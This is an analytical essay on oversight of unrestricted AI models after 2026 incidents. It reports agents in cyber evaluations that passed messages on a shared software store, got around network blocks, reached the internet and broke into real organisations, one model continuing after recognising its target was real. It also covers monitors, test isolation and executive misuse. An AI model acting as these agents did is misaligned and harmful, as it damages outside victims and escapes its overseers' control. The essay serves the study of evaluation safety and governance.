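OpenAI had a chance to stop its agents two weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool flagged unusual activity on the research network on 27 June. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were leaving messages for each other in a shared software store. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

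A week later the agents' activity brought the store down. The security team took it offline and fixed the vulnerabilities it had found, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day agents had internet access again, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. On 20 July, after another alert the day before, OpenAI connected the agents to the attack.

In late May, another team at OpenAI had seen an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The company says the leaders who dealt with the July outage didn't know about the board or understand its significance. Whoever let the tests resume was therefore probably missing the most important fact about them. Restarting a run after an incident should need separate approval from someone who has asked every team that works with those agents what it has seen.

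We don't know why the on-call staff let the June run continue. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their review did not cover the June decision. A blog commentary, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, criticises OpenAI's own report for including none of its employees' reasoning.

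One plausible explanation is that an alert about suspicious network activity looks normal when it comes from a hacking test, just as a dangerous question looks normal when it comes from a red-teamer. To tell whether the activity is permitted, the responder needs an approval that specifies where the agents may go. If it requires them to stay inside their own test machines and work separately, a shared message board is a clear violation.

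OpenAI has since made pausing the default for the most serious alerts, under the 30-minute rule described earlier, and responders can end an experiment themselves. OpenAI is also building tools to end a run if nobody answers the alert, and to halt every run of a certain kind at once. It has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

The tool for halting many runs at once would have helped in July. By 23 July, OpenAI's teams had reported shutting down all work involving the family of models responsible. The company then found another version from the same family still in use and shut it down on 29 July. A register listing the exact model version for each approved run would probably have made this one easier to find.

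OpenAI also changed its test environment. High-risk work must now run inside virtual machines, and technical controls prevent it from reaching the internet directly or through another system. The old environment blocked direct access, but the agents reached the internet through the software store.

### Who checks the network

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cyber tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, models had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

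The tests involved Irregular, an outside company that builds and helps run such evaluations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company noticed. The earliest break-in was in April, about three months before the review.

Anthropic had switched off the classifiers and its usual misuse monitoring for these six runs, but the models still had their safety training, so none was a helpful-only model. A company that requires special approval only for helpful-only models would not have required it for any of these runs.

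Sampling would probably have missed them too. A reviewer who read a random 5% of the runs would have had about a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) of opening any of the six. Reading that sample at 15 minutes per run would take about 1,760 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. By contrast, an engineer can try to reach an outside server from inside the test environment before the run starts and again during the run.

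Falsely telling the models that they had no internet access may have made things worse, because they could then treat real systems as part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real and kept attacking it. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but rejected it, while a newer research model stopped once it had evidence that the target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from so few cases. It now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of telling a model that it has no access.

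The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking evaluation 122 times in late July. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. The attempts failed and AISI knows of no resulting harm, according to its technical paper, as quoted by the developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026).

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that AISI listed this among five possible contributing factors, along with switching off some of the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI had built into their models. AISI had also not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. Any approval for the test should have named the sites the agents could visit, so that a monitor could block all others. Recording only that internet access was allowed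 would have been accurate but would not have made the test safer.

| Tester | Internet access | How the tester found out | Time until it noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked, but agents got around the block | Security alert | 11 days |
| Anthropic and Irregular | Open by mistake | Review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | About three months for the earliest case |
| AISI | Open on purpose | Unusual data transfers | Up to three days |

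AISI contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it and ended the tests. Its agents misbehaved in 8% of runs, versus six of 141,006 at Anthropic. These rates aren't comparable because AISI's agents all had internet access, while Anthropic's total includes every run in which a model could have obtained it.

thezvi finds it hard to trust Anthropic's assurance that it would notice a badly misbehaving model, since it missed these attacks until events at OpenAI made it look. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that the company had not fully explained which period, models and kinds of test the 141,006 runs covered. The letter also asked whether Anthropic could now confirm that there had been only three incidents.

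### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it began its review. On 31 August, it acknowledged that it had largely relied on a single layer of protection, the setup of the test environment. It has since added a classifier that watches for a model trying to escape or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also moved its high-risk internal cyber tests into better-isolated environments.

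Anthropic checked recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking out of the company's isolation system. It found several misconfigured environments that models had made use of, though without compromising anything outside them. Configuration errors therefore seem common enough that companies should expect them, even if most do no harm.

The company had spent months tightening its internal security before the incidents, but says this work missed evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. If a test environment contains a model that can hack and has no classifiers, the company needs to protect everyone outside the environment from that model. This is easy to overlook because the targets inside are fictional, so there seems to be little worth securing.

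### Agents that start other agents

Section 5.2.5 of Anthropic's August Risk Report covers a different kind of run. In this incident, described earlier, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task, and the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks. thezvi lists the section as an example of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. "Unrestricted" here mainly means the agents could act without asking permission, and their model may well have still refused harmful requests.

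If the company approves only the agent a person starts, the helper agents it requests can end up with permissions that nobody considered. The system that creates agents should therefore give each new agent no more permissions than the agent that requested it, and count all the agents towards the limits of the original run.

With an approval form, the employee would also have had to choose an end point for the open-ended task, and somebody would have had to supervise it. The supervisor might have noticed that the company wasn't logging this employee's use.

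On 31 August Anthropic said it was building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than those it had just introduced. It did not describe the design or give a date. One simple version would run agents with full protection by default and reject any request to run one without it unless the request included the number of an approved run. The server would then apply exactly the exceptions listed in the approval.

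Such a control would stop an employee from accidentally switching off a safeguard by copying an old configuration file. Someone who wanted the safeguards off could still invent a test and apply for approval, so the company would also need an approver who understands the work. Preventing accidents would still be a large improvement, since none of the 2026 cases seems to have involved a malicious employee.

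### Why outside testers need unrestricted models

A company that tests its own model has an interest in the result, because a finding of serious danger can delay a release. Outside evaluators can check the company's claims, but if they have only the public version, they may be measuring its refusals rather than its capabilities. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues for giving outside evaluators more access before release, including to helpful-only models and models without classifiers.

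Advocates of wider access for outside testers argue that it would reduce errors. An evaluator who can't get past the safeguards may miss a dangerous ability, and one who has no time to repeat a test after a surprising result may report an ability that isn't there. Outsiders also bring methods that the company's own staff hadn't thought of. They often have little time to test. AISI and another evaluator, Apollo, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

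Outsiders also need later access to the same version to repeat a disputed test. This conflicts with Davidson's proposal that companies delete helpful-only variants after use. A company could keep the weights in secure storage and reopen access for each repeat, but the stored weights could be stolen.

Government testers have another reason to see what a model can do without its safeguards, since they may have to prepare for someone else using it that way. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, with materially improving the security of Anthropic's systems. The company chose to work with them and benefits from saying so, but has little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses outsiders find in its products.

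The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI expects companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define the term, and they propose three levels of access. At the lowest level, evaluators can only send requests and read answers. At the middle level, they can also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. At the highest level, they can examine the whole model and fine-tune it.

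These levels are a poor guide to how dangerous the access is. An evaluator who only sends requests to a helpful-only model has the lowest level of model access, yet can get help with a weapon. An evaluator who studies the internal workings of a model that still refuses harmful requests may learn valuable trade secrets but nothing about viruses. A company should therefore decide separately how much of the model an evaluator can see and which restrictions to remove.

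### The case against wider access

Each outside organisation given access adds people who could misuse it. Suppose a company has 40 internal users and gives access to three evaluators with ten staff each. At the 0.1% yearly chance of misuse per person assumed earlier, the chance of at least one case in a year rises from 3.9% to 6.8%. An evaluator that tests models for several companies may also hold several sets of credentials, which makes it a more attractive target than any one employee of its clients.

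Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to help carry out a cyberattack, though they treat this as an extreme case. They give more attention to leaks. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its classifiers could learn how to get around them, and one who works for rival companies could accidentally pass knowledge between them. Supervising outsiders also takes up the time of security staff, who may already be in short supply.

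They think companies can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries. Evaluators could sign non-disclosure agreements and use temporary accounts that close automatically and give access only to what their task requires. For the most sensitive material, they could pass a background check and work in a supervised room. Companies could appoint one person to coordinate each evaluation, and use standard terms to avoid negotiating each time.

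This is reasonable protection against leaks and deliberate misuse, but the paper came out in January 2026, before the break-ins became public. Most of the safeguards it describes protect the company from its evaluators, and a non-disclosure agreement does not secure a test machine with an open internet connection. The victims of that summer's break-ins were outsiders, and nobody at Irregular or AISI is known to have stolen or leaked anything.

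The incidents are therefore a reason to require better test environments, but only a weak reason to admit fewer outside evaluators, because the companies' own staff made similar mistakes. OpenAI's July tests would have gone just as badly if it had kept every outsider away from its models.

### What outside testers must show

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models after the incidents, and let them resume under new rules. Every organisation that tests these models with reduced cyber safeguards has to commit to the rules. Besides the isolation and pre-run checks described earlier, Anthropic's rules tell testers to:

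- let the model try to escape from the test environment first, under close supervision and without internet access, and tell it to stop and report if it succeeds;
- confirm that each task is solvable;
- state in every prompt which targets and actions are allowed;
- run a monitor that knows these limits, alerts a person and ends the test if the model exceeds them.

If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to decide whether they can reliably catch and stop a model that goes too far. These rules cover almost everything that went wrong in the three sets of incidents. They apply only to cyber tests, although Anthropic plans to extend its guidance. A biology test in which people type questions doesn't need most of them, but one in which an agent orders laboratory supplies online would.

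An evaluator may not have done what it promised, so the company could ask for the record of each check before opening access. It could also place a harmless server outside the environment and see whether anything inside can reach it. The company should check how the evaluator vets its staff too, since Anthropic left the vetting of its contractors to vendors, and many of them did it badly.

A small non-profit evaluator that cannot afford a well-isolated environment with staff on call at night could use the company's instead. Three people spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating the Hugging Face attack for METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Using the company's environment keeps the model and the logs under the company's control, but makes the evaluator more dependent on the company it is judging.

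### Who is answerable for them

When a test run by two organisations goes wrong, each can blame the other. Anthropic supplied the models and the instructions, while Irregular supplied the environment. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is a good way to find mistakes, but it doesn't settle who should compensate the organisations the models broke into.

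An evaluator should be responsible for vetting, training and disciplining its own staff, because the company has no authority over them. The company should be responsible for deciding to remove the safeguards and for checking the conditions under which it did so. It also needs to be able to cut off the model without the evaluator's consent. Their agreement should name a person responsible for each item in the run approval, especially for confirming that the network is closed.

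A government institute is harder to hold to such an agreement, because a company may hesitate to suspend an institute whose government could regulate it. However, the institute can put its staff through national security vetting, which a private evaluator usually can't arrange. AISI declared its own incident and published a technical report within about a week. The agreement could require every tester to do the same, so that the company doesn't have to demand it from a government.

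The parties also have to agree on who can read the evaluator's logs. The company needs them to investigate misuse, but if it sees the test questions, it could train the next model to do well on them. One compromise is for the company to monitor the network traffic and the safeguard settings, while the evaluator keeps the transcripts in write-once storage. Both would agree in advance that an independent investigator may read the transcripts after a serious alert.

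## Checks on the company and its leaders

The people who approve access to an AI company's models, administer it and review the logs all work for the chief executive. They can stop a biologist from misusing a helpful-only model because they don't depend on her, but they have much less power over the chief executive, who sets their budgets and can replace them.

Leaders sometimes misuse technical access for petty reasons. In November 2016 Steve Huffman, the chief executive of the discussion site Reddit, admitted that he had secretly edited comments in which users insulted him, replacing his name with the names of their forum's moderators. He had access to the site's data and was tired of the abuse. A leader with exclusive access to a helpful-only model might, in the worst case, use it to seize power, but misuse could also start with a small grudge.

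### How an executive could get around the rules

The quickest way for a leader to get around the access and logging rules is to ask for an exemption. A chief executive might tell an administrator that he needs to see what the model can do before its release, and that a record of his questions could come up in a lawsuit. Both reasons sound plausible. The administrator then has only a security policy to justify refusing the most powerful person in the company, and that policy may let senior staff approve exceptions anyway.

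An executive who doesn't want an exemption on record can appoint the approvers instead. The log would still show the two approvals that the two-person rule requires for every request, but both would come from people who owe the executive their jobs. Choosing approvers at random doesn't help if the executive has picked everyone in the pool.

A company leader can end the review of the access log without altering it. He might move the reviewers to more urgent work, put them under a loyal manager, or shorten the time the company keeps transcripts, and each of these can look like an ordinary business decision.

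In 2002, the finance chief of the American telecoms company WorldCom, Scott Sullivan, asked its head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, to postpone an audit that was close to exposing a fraud. She went to the head of the board's audit committee instead, and that month the company announced that it had misstated its accounts by $3.8 billion. Cooper could do this because she had a way to reach the board without going through Sullivan.

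### No exemptions by rank

A company can start with a rule that nobody gets access because of seniority. The rule rarely interferes with executives' work, since they need test results and almost never need the model itself. It also helps protect against a thief who writes to an administrator, posing as the chief executive, to ask for access.

A chief executive who can write the access policy can also change it. The company could require the board's consent for any change to the policy, and have the access system automatically notify the directors when someone changes a setting the policy covers.

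Forethought wants security that holds against even the most senior insiders, and recommends a red team that tries, under realistic conditions, to get unauthorised access to a model without guardrails. The team could request access in the chief executive's name without warning the administrators. If an administrator quickly grants it, the written policy provides little protection.

Forethought acknowledges that many of its security measures could slow down work or create legal risk, and it thinks leaders are more likely to keep measures that cause little friction. A chief executive can more easily abolish a rule that the whole research staff already dislikes, which is a good reason to apply the strictest rules only to the few models that need them.

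### Boards and trusts

A board committee could see every exception to the access rules, including who received it, which restrictions came off, why, and for how long. If exceptions are as rare as they should be, the directors could read the list in a few minutes. The access system should send them the list directly, because managers could omit their own exceptions if they compiled it. The committee's consent should also be required to end the log review or dismiss the person who runs it.

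Executives shouldn't sit on the committee that oversees them. In May 2024, OpenAI's board formed a safety and security committee that included the chief executive, Sam Altman. He left it that September, when OpenAI turned it into an independent oversight committee.

Even independent directors may find their power hard to use. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, he was back within five days, and all but one of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Directors whose only option is to fire a popular chief executive will usually do nothing. Refusing the executive a single exemption is a much smaller step, and few employees would resign over it.

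Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, choose some of its directors, and can compel an outside review. The trustees choose their own successors, so a chief executive can't appoint friendly ones. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trustees will also order a review only if they suspect something is wrong, so they need the list of exceptions as much as the directors do.

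### Auditors and other independent groups

An outside auditor can compare the company's list of approved users with the permissions on its servers, which a part-time director can't do. But if management hires and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and another $27 million for other work, and it approved accounts that hid large debts. Since 2002, US law has required the audit committee of a listed company to hire and oversee the auditor. An AI company's board could likewise hire and oversee the auditor of model access.

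Some AI evaluators have commercial ties to the companies they assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for evaluation work, although the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies. Charities can pay for the work instead, and METR's *Updates* page records commitments of around $71 million in six months.

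Forethought would go further and involve several independent groups, so that a leader can't silence them all. It would share information about capabilities and their use with many employees, government officials, legislators, AI safety institutes and auditors. Involving more groups also increases the risk of leaks. Suppose, for illustration, that each group has a 50% chance of noticing and reporting a leader's misuse, and a 1% chance each year of leaking something dangerous, independently of the others.

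| Independent groups | Chance that at least one reports the misuse | Chance of a leak in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 75% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 4.9% |

The second group raises the chance of a report by 25 percentage points. The fourth and fifth together raise it by only about nine points, while adding about two points to the yearly risk of a leak. With these numbers, two or three groups seem enough if they are independent. If the chief executive chose all three, or if they all rely on the same incomplete log, they may miss the same misuse.

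Leaks are a realistic concern. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its public-facing systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A company can limit what a leak could expose by giving each group only the access it needs. For example, a group that checks the list of exceptions doesn't need to query the model or read transcripts.

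Governments can act as a check on an AI company, but they can also misuse AI themselves. Forethought counts heads of state among the people most likely to use AI in a coup, so a company that reports only to the president's officials may be informing the person who poses the threat. Forethought wants legislators to receive the information too, including several from each major party. It also favours contracts under which the company and the government can each veto especially dangerous uses.

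For the same reason, Forethought opposes merging the leading AI projects into one government-backed project unless necessary to reduce other risks. Nobody outside that project would have a comparable model, or the expertise to tell what its leaders were doing with their own. Forethought accepts that a single project might have better security and be under less pressure to race.

### Whistleblowers

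If the board, the auditors and the log reviewers all fail, an employee may still know what happened. For example, an administrator who sets up a secret account for an executive knows the account exists even if nobody records it.

California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, forbids companies to punish certain employees who report a serious danger to the authorities or to a manager who can act on it. Large developers must also provide a channel for anonymous internal reports. Officers and directors receive these reports at least quarterly, but the company doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it. That exception is valuable here because an accused chief executive could otherwise try to find out who made the report.

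The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An ordinary administrator may not qualify, and a vendor's contractor probably doesn't. A company could extend the same protection by contract to everyone who runs, reviews or uses its access system.

Employees also need to know whom they can talk to. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones.

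Whoever is right, an OpenAI employee who reads about the dismissals may decide that talking to an evaluator is too risky. A company can reduce this fear by publishing a short list of what staff may not tell evaluators and allowing everything else, so that people who want to report a leader don't have to guess which conversations could get them fired.

### What the law requires

Laws in California and New York and a code of practice in the European Union require companies to report on their internal use of AI. California's SB 53 imposes this duty on large developers, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has substantially the same text, according to Delaney and colleagues.

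| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to report | A plan for managing catastrophic risk, including from internal use, and summaries of risk assessments | The same | How the company uses the model, and its security measures |
| To whom | The plan to the public, the summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services | The plan to the public, the summaries to a state office | The European AI Office |
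| How often | Summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The same | For each model, with later updates |
| Are unrestricted models named? | No | No | Only in connection with outside evaluators |

Neither state law sets a minimum standard for the plan. The company has to describe how it manages the risks of internal use and then follow that description. If it wrote that it limits access to "appropriate personnel", it could comply while letting a thousand people query a helpful-only model.

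SB 53 also covers only catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It would not cover an executive who secretly used a model to plan a political campaign. Companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Anthropic's contractors accidentally had access for eleven months, but that probably wouldn't count as a critical safety incident because nobody is known to have been harmed.

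The EU code deals more directly with access inside companies. Companies that sign it promise to protect against insider threats, including through background checks on people who could get at the weights of unreleased models. The code also calls for signatories to give outside evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model, but it doesn't require companies to report how many employees can use that version. It binds only the companies that sign it, though others must still show that they comply with the underlying law, the AI Act. Delaney and colleagues find it less clear that the Act covers internal use at all.

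Illinois will require audits starting in 2028. This could be an improvement on California and New York, where regulators mostly have to trust the company's summary. But an auditor who only checks whether a company follows its plan won't notice a problem the plan leaves out. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, for example, left out the feedback platforms its contractors used every day.

### Counting the people with access

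Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) propose that companies tell regulators how many employees and contractors can use model versions with reduced safety filters, such as the helpful-only models that red-teamers use. Companies would also explain how they grant access and whether they log every interaction.

The company would report every three months even if little had changed. If a new model or a serious incident undermined its earlier argument that internal use was safe, the company would have 14 days to send an update. It would also have to present the strongest arguments against its conclusions and explain any evidence it left out.

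The number of people with access depends on who is counted. Suppose 40 people are eligible to use a helpful-only model, but only six have access open on the day of the report. Another 15 engineers can change the code of an automated job that queries the model every night, and four administrators could grant themselves access. The company could truthfully report six, 40 or 59. A regulator should ask for the largest figure, which includes everyone who could have reached the model during the quarter, and for the number who did.

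The total would also conceal whether any leaders have access, since one of the 59 users might be the chief executive. The report could separately state how many senior executives have access and how many exceptions the company made to its normal rules. Both numbers should be zero in most quarters, so readers would ask about any that weren't.

Delaney and colleagues would put all the material on insiders in a confidential annex, for much the same reason companies rarely publish security test results. The details of vetting and monitoring clearly belong there.

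But if only a regulator sees the annex, the public has to trust that the regulator reads it, understands it and is willing to act. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that the usefulness of reporting depends on how well the regulator can assess what it receives. The regulator may also have reasons to keep quiet, for example if its government uses the company's models.

The best compromise seems to be for companies to publish the totals and the number of exceptions and keep the rest confidential. Journalists and legislators could then see that one company has 60 users and another 3,000, and ask why. That would give the second company a reason to cut its number before the next report.

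### What METR has reviewed

METR has carried out several of the most detailed outside reviews of AI companies' safety claims. In October 2025 it published its review of Anthropic's first report on the risk that a model would sabotage the company's work. For that review, METR read the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review of it, and interviewed key employees.

A second review, for Claude Opus 4.6, followed in March 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions that Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for the review. METR (2026) also judged each of the report's five redactions. It thought that publishing the passages would have some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though it had a reservation about one of them.

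METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May 2026 it wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the company's claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a no. METR still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the report.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and told it privately how staff used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started running copies of themselves on a small scale without permission, but couldn't have made such an operation very hard to stop.

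To get this access, METR let any company withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information. Companies could also remove such information from the report, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant. METR left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little bearing on the risk, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies. METR said the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

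METR deserves credit for admitting this, but these reviews were about what models might do, not what staff or executives might do with them. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, may be doing the review closest to that question. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report. The contractors' access without classifiers is directly relevant to the risk from those weapons. However, SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish its findings.

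### Two hundred readers inside the company

Anthropic requires the unredacted version of its risk reports to reach at least 200 employees. This gives staff a chance to object if the public version is misleading.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of the August report said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the company had already passed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was true if the central estimate was right, but it sounded much more certain than the private version.

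If each of 200 readers independently had a 2% chance of objecting to a misleading statement, there would be a 98% chance that at least one did (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). In practice, people often wait for someone else to speak, and a dismissal can silence many of them at once. Readers also may not know to object if the report omits something, such as an executive's unlogged access.

Some of the 200 readers use unrestricted models themselves, so the section on staff monitoring should go only to a smaller group who don't. All 200 could safely read the number of users and the list of exceptions.

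### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Evaluators have started work at Anthropic, and OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November.

At Anthropic, six METR employees have company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Their access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that staff can otherwise talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions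 were justified.

The first results show that redactions can still remove a lot of evidence. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know that some is missing.

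OpenAI's terms are narrower. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors and gave each a specific subject, such as the behaviour of models in its largest reinforcement learning run. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI often approves the research teams' members and chooses which staff they can speak to. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to a researcher in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

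If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. These terms may be tolerable for a study of how models behave. They would work very badly for an employee who wanted to report an executive's secret account, because OpenAI would learn about the contact before the employee could discuss the account in any detail.

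OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the four projects but notes that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

Neither company's published terms specify whether evaluators may inspect the records of who can use an unrestricted model. OpenAI probably doesn't allow it for now. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what assessors may receive. The list includes source code, training data and monitoring systems, but doesn't mention records of staff permissions. An assessor could see that a monitor had flagged a model's behaviour without learning which employees were exempt from the monitor.

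Staff access records are not among the categories Anthropic has said are off limits, so METR may be able to ask for them, but records of customers' exemptions might count as customer data. METR's team also has much other work, and its published reviews have focused on the models.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But Anthropic invited METR and could presumably decline to renew the arrangement, while a bank can't choose its regulator or end the examination. Even a regulator's examiners can come under pressure to soften their findings. Carmen Segarra, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, said she lost her job in 2012 because she wouldn't soften a finding about the bank. The New York Fed denied her claim, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit.

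A basic inspection of access records would take an evaluator a few days. If 200 accounts and exemptions could reach an unrestricted model and 20 of them had no valid approval, a random sample of 20 would have nearly a 90% chance of including at least one without valid approval. The evaluator could read every executive's entry instead of sampling them, and ask the log reviewers in private whether anyone had told them to stop looking. The evaluator should draw the sample from the settings on the servers, since a list from the company would leave out any account its leaders wanted to hide.
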